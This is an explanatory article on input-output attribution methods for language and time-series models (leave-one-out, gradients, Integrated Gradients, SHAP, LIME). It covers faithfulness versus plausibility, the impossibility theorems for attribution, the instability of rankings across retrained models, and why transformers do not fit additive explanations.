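# Can explanations of language models and time-series models be made faithful?

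## What input-output explanations are and what makes one faithful

An input-output explanation identifies the parts of the input that led a machine-learning model to a particular output. For a model that labels film reviews, it might list the words that pushed a review towards "negative". For a model that monitors hospital patients, it might list the readings and the hours that raised an alarm. Such explanations leave out the computation between input and output. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can easily have one property without the other.

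Language models and time-series models both take sequences as input. A language model takes text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then uses the embeddings to compute either a class, such as positive or negative, or a probability for each token that might come next. A time-series model takes a grid of T time steps by D variables. For example, 48 hourly readings of ten vital signs make a grid of 480 numbers. The model outputs a class, such as a diagnosis, or a forecast of later values.

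Either way, an explanation accounts for a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the score or probability of one class. For a forecaster, it is the predicted value of one variable at one future time. For a language model writing an answer, it is the probability of one token, so a ten-token answer needs ten explanations. Below, f(x) is that number and x₁, …, x_d are the parts of the input. An attribution gives each part a number for its contribution to f(x). The person asking chooses the parts, which can be tokens or sentences in a text, or single cells of the grid or whole variables in a time series.

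People want attributions largely to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen posts right. But their explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of which were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that its accuracy on similar posts could not reveal.

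Other interpretability research studies the inside of the model. Circuit analysis searches for the components that compute an output, and probing tests what information a layer holds. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, distinguishes what a model used from how the model processed it. If a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an attribution may put most of the weight on "France" and some on "capital", but it doesn't show how the model gets from France to Paris. The distinction is slightly less clear for attention weights and relevance propagation, which turn quantities from inside the network into scores on the input.

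### Five ways to give each input a number

Most attribution methods need a baseline x′, a value that stands for the absence of an input part, such as zero, an average or a mask token.

The simplest method is leave-one-out removal. Replace part i with its baseline value, keep everything else, and record how far the output moves:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to sentiment classifiers. They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which was labeled strongly positive.

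The input gradient replaces removal with a very small change. It is the slope of the output with respect to each input:

$$\mathrm{Grad}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013) justified using these slopes to explain image classifiers on the grounds that, close enough to x, the class score is approximately a linear function with the slopes as its weights. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the method takes little compute. A token's embedding holds many numbers, so the user has to combine many slopes into one score. Simonyan and colleagues had the same difficulty with colour channels and kept the largest absolute slope for each pixel, which discards the sign.

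A slope can also miss an input that plainly matters. Take a score that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though x is the only reason that the score is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this case to motivate Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

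$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The line from 0 to 2 crosses the stretch where the score rises, so x gets an attribution of 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

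The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let the input parts "arrive" one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when part i arrives, and average over all the orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all d parts, S is a group of parts already present, and v(S) is the model's output when only the parts in S are present. A model normally has no setting for "only these parts", so v(S) needs a definition. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines it as the average output expected given the values of the parts in S. The paper suggests estimating this by replacing the missing parts with values from other data, as if the parts were independent of each other. The sum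 runs over every subset of the other parts, and the number of subsets doubles with each part added. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 parts, so software has to sample subsets for a paragraph of text or a grid of 480 readings.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a surrogate model. It makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

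$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps part i and 0 if not, D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The fitted coefficients wᵢ are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of words with non-zero coefficients so a person could understand the result.

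### One sentence, two answers

A two-word example is enough to make these methods disagree. Let n be 1 if the word "not" is present and 0 otherwise, let g do the same for "good", and let a sentiment model compute

f = 2g − 3ng.

"Good" alone scores 2, "not" alone scores 0, the empty text scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. Everything about this model is visible, so we can work out any explanation of "not good" by hand.

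Leave-one-out removes one word at a time from "not good" and compares the scores. Removing "not" raises the score from −1 to 2, so "not" gets −3. Removing "good" raises it from −1 to 0, so "good" gets −1. The gradient gives the same values, since the slope in n is −3g = −3 and the slope in g is 2 − 3n = −1. The two methods agree because the score is linear in each word when the other is fixed.

The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, for an average of +0.5. "Not" adds 0 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, for an average of −1.5. Integrated Gradients moves n and g together from 0 to 1 and averages the slopes along that line. At a point α, the slopes are −3α for "not" and 2 − 3α for "good", which again average to −1.5 and +0.5.

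LIME can give "good" a positive or a negative coefficient for the same model, depending on how it weights the copies of the text. If all four versions get equal weight, the best linear fit has coefficients −1.5 and +0.5, the second being for "good". As the weighting narrows until only the nearest copies count, the coefficients approach −3 and −1. If each deleted word multiplies a copy's weight by ε, the coefficient of "good" is −1 + 3ε/(1 + ε), which changes sign at ε = ½.

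| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Input gradient | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| LIME, equal weights | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| LIME, very narrow weighting | −3 | −1 | −4 |

Some methods therefore give "good" a negative value and others a positive one. Both are correct, because "good" lowers the score when "not" is already present but raises it on average across contexts with and without "not". A user who sees only "good: +0.5" cannot tell which of these effects the number measures.

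Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalised this pattern in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proving that eight popular methods, including all five here, amount to fitting a linear function to the model near the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs they consider and in how they measure the error of the fit. The gradient uses an infinitely small neighbourhood, Integrated Gradients uses the line to the baseline, and LIME and SHAP use differently weighted sets of partial inputs. The choice of neighbourhood may not matter if the model is linear, but Han and colleagues argue that for any other model it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

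Shapley and Integrated Gradients agree on "not good" because both divide a product such as ng equally between its factors, but they can disagree on other functions. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

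### Baselines and completeness

The last column of the table separates the methods in another way. The change in score from the empty text to "not good" is −1, and the Shapley values and Integrated Gradients add up to exactly that. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where aᵢ is the attribution of part i. Lundberg and Lee call a closely related condition local accuracy. Shapley values have the property because the changes along any order of arrival add up to the total change. Integrated Gradients has it by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and a user can check a computed result by comparing the two sides. Leave-one-out and the gradient have no such property. The equal-weights LIME fit reaches −1 in the table only by luck: it also has an intercept of 0.75, so its own prediction for "not good" is −0.25, well off the true score.

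*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives the main reason to want completeness: it ties the size and sign of attributions to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

That 2023 paper lists completeness as one axiom among several. Completeness is not enough on its own, because it fixes only the total, which can be divided among the inputs in many ways. In the example, +9 for "not" and −10 for "good" would also be complete.

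The total depends on the baseline. If the baseline for "not good" is the word "not" instead of the empty text, Integrated Gradients gives "not" 0 and "good" −1. If the baseline is "good", it gives "not" −3 and "good" 0. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case with the product x₁x₂ as "disagreement without error". The scores differ because each baseline sets up a different comparison, and each set of scores is correct for its own baseline.

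Choosing a baseline is difficult for real models. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and gets a score near zero from the model, such as a black image. For text, they use an embedding of all zeros. They concede that this matches no valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the attribution scores dramatically. In time series, zero is often a meaningful measurement, so a heart rate of zero can't stand for a missing reading.

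Baselines also produce off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A model trained only on whole sentences may respond oddly to a sentence with a word missing, and the attribution then reflects that odd response as well as the word's importance. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that Shapley values have this problem because calculating them involves running the model on so many mixtures of input and baseline.

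### Faithful and plausible

If several methods can each be correct by their own definition, that kind of correctness is a weak standard. The stronger standard in common use is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it. This may be worse than no explanation, because the judge will rely on it.

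*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If we instead asked people which words they would go by and presented their answer as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

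An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its predictions.

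Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of "reasoning process" in the literature, only tests that rest on unstated assumptions. One such assumption is that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues object that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through different steps. The five methods above depend only on the function from input to output, so they must give identical attributions to two models that compute the same function in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue, but it means the attributions can at best be true of how a model behaves. A claim about the steps of its computation needs other evidence.

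Shapley values are thin even as accounts of behaviour. Compare the model f = 2g − 3ng with a second model, f = −1.5n + 0.5g. Both score "not good" at −1, with Shapley values of −1.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good". But deleting "good" raises the first model's score to 0 and lowers the second's to −1.5, because "good" always helps in the second model. The Shapley values therefore do not distinguish a model that handles negation from one that only adds up words. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sets a minimum standard that an explanation should reveal something about the model that the prediction alone does not. How much it reveals depends on what the user can already assume about the model.

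Later in 2020, the same two researchers called the requirement itself "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Their example was a type of classifier in which one component, the selector, picks some words from a text and another, the predictor, predicts the class from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could determine the class itself and encode it in its selection, for example by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the system's output from the positions of the selected words alone. For one system, it was right on 69% of film reviews, against 50% by chance. They note that nothing rules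 out the predictor using such a code, but that this result does not prove it does.

One proposal defines faithfulness as accurate information about what caused the decision, and adds that the explanation must convey that information in the way its readers expect. For example, the attribution of +0.5 to "good" is accurate as an average over contexts, but many readers will wrongly take it to mean that the sentence would score lower without the word.

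### Evidence in place of an answer key

Anyone can check an explanation of the "not good" example against the formula. A trained network has millions or billions of parameters and no such simple summary, and if people already knew its reasons, they would not need the explanation. Human labels can't be used for the check either, because they record what a model should rely on, while an explanation must also be right about the model's mistakes. When a method highlights "the" and "a" in a film review, either the model relies on those words or the method is wrong, and the highlight looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because, they wrote, no empirical test they could think of separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method or from side effects of altering the data.

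Lyu and colleagues sort the ways of testing faithfulness without known correct explanations into six kinds. One kind uses axioms, which are properties that any faithful method supposedly must have. Violating an axiom can count against a method, but satisfying all of them does not prove it faithful. Another kind uses data or models built so that the informative inputs are known in advance, though these are simpler than real cases. A third tests whether a person or a second model can predict the model's outputs from its explanations. This test is unreliable when the explanation directly reveals the output.

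Removal tests delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, or keep only those, and measure how much the output changes. The usual measures are comprehensiveness for deleting and sufficiency for keeping. Stability tests check whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. Lyu and colleagues do not recommend stability tests as evidence of faithfulness, because a model may recognise one cat by its body and a nearly identical one by its ears, in which case faithful explanations would differ. They also do not accept agreement with human judgement as evidence, because it measures plausibility. A self-explanation, which is a language model's own written account of why it gave its output, calls for the same scepticism because it can sound right regardless of what the model did.

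Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test, because an explanation loses information when it simplifies the model. Instead of a yes or no, they ask for degrees of faithfulness, established for particular models, tasks or regions of the input. This is sensible, but a degree still has to be measured by some standard, and that standard can favour one method from the start. For example, one check that Lyu and colleagues discuss requires an attribution's sign to match the direction the output moves when the input is removed. Leave-one-out passes automatically, because its attribution is that change in output. In the phrase "not good", the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both fail the check on the word "good".

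## What proofs say about giving each input a score

A positive attribution suggests that weakening an input will lower the model's output. In one small model, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give "good" in "not good" a positive score, but weakening it does not lower the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general limit. If the model could be any member of a rich enough class, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the output changes near the input.

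### One input is enough

With a single input, completeness fixes the attribution entirely, because it has to equal f(x) − f(x′). Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| f(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| f(x) = max(x, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The first two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1. But if the input rises to 1.1, the output of x rises to 1.1 and the output of 3x − 2x² falls to 0.88, so a user who has only the score can't tell whether the output will rise or fall.

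The model max(x, 1 − x) equals x for every input above ½. Its output is 1 at both the input and the baseline, so the attribution is 0, even though the output near the input rises one for one with x. People read zeros as "no effect". For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers on cancer trials who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to the survival results.

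These scores are all calculated correctly, but the user wanted to know about inputs near 1, and the baseline is not near 1.

### The theorem and its proof

To cover every possible way of reading the scores, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours, g₀ or g₁, the model follows as input j moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, g₀ could be a rising output and g₁ a falling one. The user sees the attributions and nothing else, and applies some rule to choose between g₀ and g₁, possibly with an element of chance. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all models in the class that follow g₀. Its sensitivity is the same thing for models that follow g₁. For any rule,

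$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A user who ignores the scores and picks g₁ with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. So in the worst case, no method of using the scores does better than ignoring them.

The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does the usual form of SHAP, which fills in missing values without regard to the values present. The input must also vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of width δ on either side of that value. The class of models must contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ near the input and consist of straight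 pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can represent. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, which can't represent these functions and whose scores do show how they behave.

The proof builds two models that differ in the way the user cares about but have the same scores. The first model depends on input j alone and follows g₀ near the current value of j. By linearity and completeness, the attribution of j is the output at the current input minus the average output over the baseline. Farther away, the model is a straight line with a slope we can choose. Changing the slope changes the average over the baseline but not the behaviour near the input, so some slope makes the attribution exactly zero. The second model is built the same way from g₁. All the attributions are then the same for both models, so any rule that uses them to choose between g₀ and g₁ picks g₁ with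 the same probability τ for both. The rule is right about the first model with probability 1 − τ and about the second with probability τ. The model max(x, 1 − x) in the table is a small example, where bending the function far from the input changed a score from 1 to 0.

Sensor readings vary continuously, so a time-series model can meet the conditions directly. Text is less straightforward because it is discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the argument to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. But if the user asks only whether a word is present or absent, the input has two values, and the one-input example no longer applies because f(1) − f(0) fully describes the word's effect. The difficulty with interactions between words, as in "not good", remains.

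### Worst cases and trained models

A worst-case theorem does not show whether the worst case occurs in practice. Training favors some of the functions a network could represent over others, so it may never produce the pairs of functions used in the proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to worry anyway. The first is how often an attribution has the opposite sign to the slope, even in very simple models. Let f(x) = ax² − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and use a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square ¾. At x = 1 the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between ½ and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. For a wider family of such polynomials, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

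They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test examples, and asked whether raising or lowering a given feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They got the true answers by running the network on copies of each example with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

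This is good evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem. But both questions are about small changes to one feature, which favours local methods, and none of the eight datasets is text or a time series.

### Asking the model directly

The constructive half of the result is simple. To learn how the output changes near the input, one can run the model on nearby inputs and compare the outputs.

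Bilodeau and colleagues work out what this costs for one question. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of input, and the user wants to distinguish a model that ignores input j up to a distance δ from one whose output moves by at least ε somewhere in that range. The user runs the model at n random points in the range and concludes that it responds if the output moves at any of them. This procedure never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real response with probability

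$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect a response 92% of the time. The impossibility proof still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients when L is known, because it also covers models with limited slopes.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several inputs may change together. For ten inputs and the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A paragraph of text or a grid of 480 readings has far too many inputs for this kind of exhaustive search, at least if the search has to work for every model in the class.

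Many practical questions take much less computation to answer because they specify which alternative inputs to test. It takes one extra run of the model to check whether an alarm would still sound if the last heart-rate reading were five beats lower, and twenty to check whether any of twenty replacement words would flip a review's label. The answers are exact for those inputs, although an altered input may be unlike the data the model was trained on.

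### No best method for every neighbourhood

Defining the question first also settles much of the choice between methods. Han and colleagues showed that eight common methods all fit a linear function near the input, and derived a "no free lunch" theorem from that result. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over the whole input space. Any explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. This is because the explanation must be wrong by at least d at some input, so its worst error is at least d in any neighbourhood containing that input.

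For example, every straight line differs from the model 3x − 2x² by at least ¼ at some input from 0 to 1. The gradient at x = 1 gives the line 2 − x, which is accurate very close to 1 but predicts 2 at the baseline, x = 0, where the output is 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes from 0 to 1 and gets +1. The corresponding line, y = x, is correct at both ends but rises at x = 1, where the model is falling.

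Han and colleagues prove only that a bad neighbourhood exists somewhere, possibly far from anything the user cares about. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows a more serious problem for complete and linear methods, which can fail in the range around the input that the user asked about.

Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is itself linear. By this standard, they recommend gradients or SmoothGrad for continuous inputs, and LIME, SHAP or leave-one-out for inputs that are either on or off. None of the eight methods suits inputs with many discrete values, because none of them tries the other values. A position in a sentence is such an input if the user wants to know how a different word there would change the output.

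The choice of neighbourhood also affects which explanation method does best in a test. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict countries' life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking was good, this should barely change the output. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

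### What a gradient leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues do prove that the gradient reliably distinguishes a flat response from a steep one over a small enough range, but how small the range must be depends on the model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* makes this weakness precise by defining when an explanation is informative. Suppose a user knows the model's class, its output at one input, and an explanation of that output. The explanation is informative if it rules out some combination of outputs at other, randomly drawn inputs that was possible without it. For the class of all differentiable functions, gradients are never informative. For any outputs at a finite number of other inputs, some differentiable function has those outputs and also the reported gradient, because its slope can change immediately beside the explained input. SHAP is uninformative in the same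 sense for decision trees of unlimited depth.

Some scores become informative when the class of models is restricted. Gradients do if there is a known limit on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes, and SHAP does for trees of limited depth. An explanation would therefore be more useful if it came with a guarantee about the model's smoothness or simplicity. The proofs cover tabular data, and the paper leaves text and language models to future work.

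### Rankings that should survive retraining

These results all concern explanations of a single model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study what happens when a model is retrained.

Suppose a hospital model receives readings a and b from two equally good thermometers on the same patient. One training run might produce 0.9a + 0.1b and another 0.1a + 0.9b. Because a and b are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, the two models make nearly the same predictions and are equally accurate, but they rank the thermometers in opposite orders. This is the Rashomon property, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Formally, for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, there are models f and f′ in the class such that

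$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

Here φⱼ(f) is the overall importance of input j in model f, for example its average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. Caraker and colleagues show that symmetry is enough to produce such pairs of models. If swapping two inputs leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside a model that ranks one above the other gives a second model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking.

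They prove that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts j above k whenever j is more important in the model, stable if it is the same for every model in the class, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total.

A complete ranking must put one thermometer first, say a. If the ranking is stable, it puts a first for every model. But some model relies more on b, and a faithful ranking of that model puts b first, so a ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

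Caraker and colleagues formalised the argument in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The core theorem's only assumption is the Rashomon property, so it applies wherever that property holds. Their estimates of how unequal the scores become for particular types of model depend on further assumptions.

The theorem limits rankings meant to hold across retrained models, not explanations of one fixed model. With a single model, there is no stability requirement to meet, and sorting the inputs by importance gives a faithful ranking, apart from exact ties. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed pipeline with a fixed random seed gives a reproducible ranking. In 50 models they trained on a breast-cancer dataset, the order of two tumour measurements, worst perimeter and worst area, flipped 48% of the time. Each ranking correctly described its own model, but it would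 be a mistake to publish one of them as a finding about which measurement matters more for cancer.

Instability of this kind seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of inputs changed order in more than a tenth of the models. Correlation alone does not cause these changes. In a set of loan records, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never changed order, because age was clearly more important. The evidence for text is only suggestive. Across five fine-tuning runs of DistilBERT, a small language model, rankings by attention were unstable for 14.5% of adjacent token pairs.

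The proposed remedy is to average the importances over about 25 retrained models and report inputs with near-equal importance as ties. This is sensible for claims about the data or the training procedure, but it is not suited to explaining why the model now running in a hospital raised a particular alarm, since that model may rely almost entirely on one thermometer.

### Single inputs and unseen ones

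A more practical objection is that even correct attributions may not teach users much. An attribution describes one input that the user already has, so it gives little basis for predicting what the model will do with very different inputs, where unexpected failures are most worrying. A user could perhaps learn as much by running the model on a test set and looking for patterns in its mistakes.

Collecting more attributions does not remove the difficulty in principle. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* extends its negative results to any finite number of explanations, because a rich enough class contains functions that fit all of them but behave arbitrarily at other inputs. But the same is true of ordinary testing, where any finite number of correct predictions is compatible with arbitrary behaviour elsewhere. Engineers still run tests because trained models are not arbitrary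 and new inputs often resemble old ones.

The objection rules out treating a few attributions as a description of the whole model, but it leaves room for narrower claims. In the newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, a high weight on "Posting" suggested that the model was relying on message headers. Anyone can test that by deleting the headers from a few hundred new posts and counting how many predictions change. The attribution was useful for choosing this test. The classifier made so few errors that looking through them might not have led to it.

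There is also some evidence that attributions are useful for more than finding shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) found that token attributions helped people edit texts to fool a language classifier. This took a lot of human effort and explored only small changes to existing texts, but anyone could confirm each success by running the classifier on the edited text. The paper that proves the informativeness theorems also accepts attributions as an aid to exploring data and debugging. Its concern is medical, legal and other high-stakes uses, where someone may act on a conclusion about the model's behaviour without checking it.

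## Why transformers do not fit methods that add up word scores

The limits proved so far hold for broad classes of models. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have a further problem. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a basic transformer cannot compute a sum of separate word scores except in trivial cases. LIME explains a model by fitting such a sum. Users often read other attributions the same way, expecting the output to fall by 2 when they remove a word with a score of 2.

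### Attention takes an average

A transformer processes a text in layers, and each layer keeps one vector per token. To update the vector at one position, an attention step gives every token j a score zⱼ, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and takes a weighted average:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here vⱼ is a vector that the layer computes from token j. The weights are positive and sum to one. A small feed-forward network then transforms the average together with the position's own vector. After the last layer, a classifier computes its prediction from the vector at a single position, the first in BERT and the last in GPT-2.

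An additive model gives each token tᵢ a fixed score w(tᵢ) and outputs

$$F = b + \sum_i w(t_i)$$

where b is an offset and F is the log odds, the logarithm of the positive class's probability divided by the negative class's.

The proof compares a one-layer transformer with an additive model on a text that repeats one token k times. Every copy has the same embedding, so every copy gets the same attention score and the same vector v. Softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k, and the average of k identical vectors is v. The vector at the classifier's position doesn't depend on k either. The transformer therefore gives the same output for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect". The additive model adds w("perfect") for each copy, so the two can agree only if that score is zero. If the score can vary with position, it still has to be zero at every position after the first. The only additive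 functions the transformer can match are therefore constants and functions of the first token alone.

This proof assumes one layer and no information about word order. The first assumption is easy to drop. After one layer, all positions hold the same vector, and it is the same for every k, so the same argument applies to the next layer. In GPT-2, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, but averaging fewer identical vectors still gives the same vector.

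The second assumption is harder to drop. Practical transformers add position information to the embeddings, so the copies are no longer identical. Leemann and colleagues argue that the feed-forward network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible text, which no network of realistic size could do. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a sum of scores is their average times the number of tokens. A network that could work out the length from the positions would need only one multiplication to turn the average into the sum. BERT also puts a special classification token before every text. In the proof, it is an ordinary token, but with it present, adding copies of "perfect" does shift the average.

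For practical models, the evidence comes from experiments. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with known scores, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", and drew the labels so that the true log odds were the sum of the scores. They trained BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and an ordinary fully connected network on these texts, then tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The fully connected network's output rose with each copy roughly as it should. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers did not change this.

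In this experiment, SHAP should give each copy a score of 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones, because the models' output stayed nearly constant while SHAP divided it among more copies. The models had failed to learn the sum, and SHAP's calculation was correct. This failure matters most to people who use explanations to learn about the data.

A four-layer BERT with normal position information scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, so an additive model has to give "perfect" a score of zero when it is the second word. BERT scored "worst" at −2.6, so the additive model would predict −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's actual output was 0.0, about halfway between its scores for the two words.

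### Two numbers for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that takes an average too. The Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, gives each token a value v, which is the output when the token stands alone, and an importance s, which sets its weight against other tokens:

$$F(t) = \sum_i a_i\, v(t_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose "good" has value 2 and importance 0, and "not" has value −3 and importance ln 3. In "not good", the exponentials are 1 and 3, so "good" gets a weight of ¼ and "not" a weight of ¾. The output is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75.

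Removing "not" leaves 2, so its effect on the output is −1.75 − 2 = −3.75. Removing "good" leaves −3, so its effect is +1.25. These effects add up to −2.5 and not to −1.75, but an additive model with an offset of 0.75 can absorb the difference and match all three texts. It fails once a word appears twice:

| Text | SLALOM | Additive model (offset 0.75, "good" 1.25, "not" −3.75) |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 2 |
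| not | −3 | −3 |
| not good | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| good good | 2 | 3.25 |
| not good good | −1 | −0.5 |

Removing one "good" changes the output by 1.25 in "not good", by 0.75 in "not good good" and by 0 in "good good", so no single score for "good" can equal all three changes.

If a model follows SLALOM's formula exactly, 2n − 1 runs are enough to compute the scores for n tokens. Running each token alone gives its value, and n − 1 runs on pairs of tokens give the importances, up to a constant added to all of them. This procedure is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to several thousand runs. A fast version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, and a more accurate version uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

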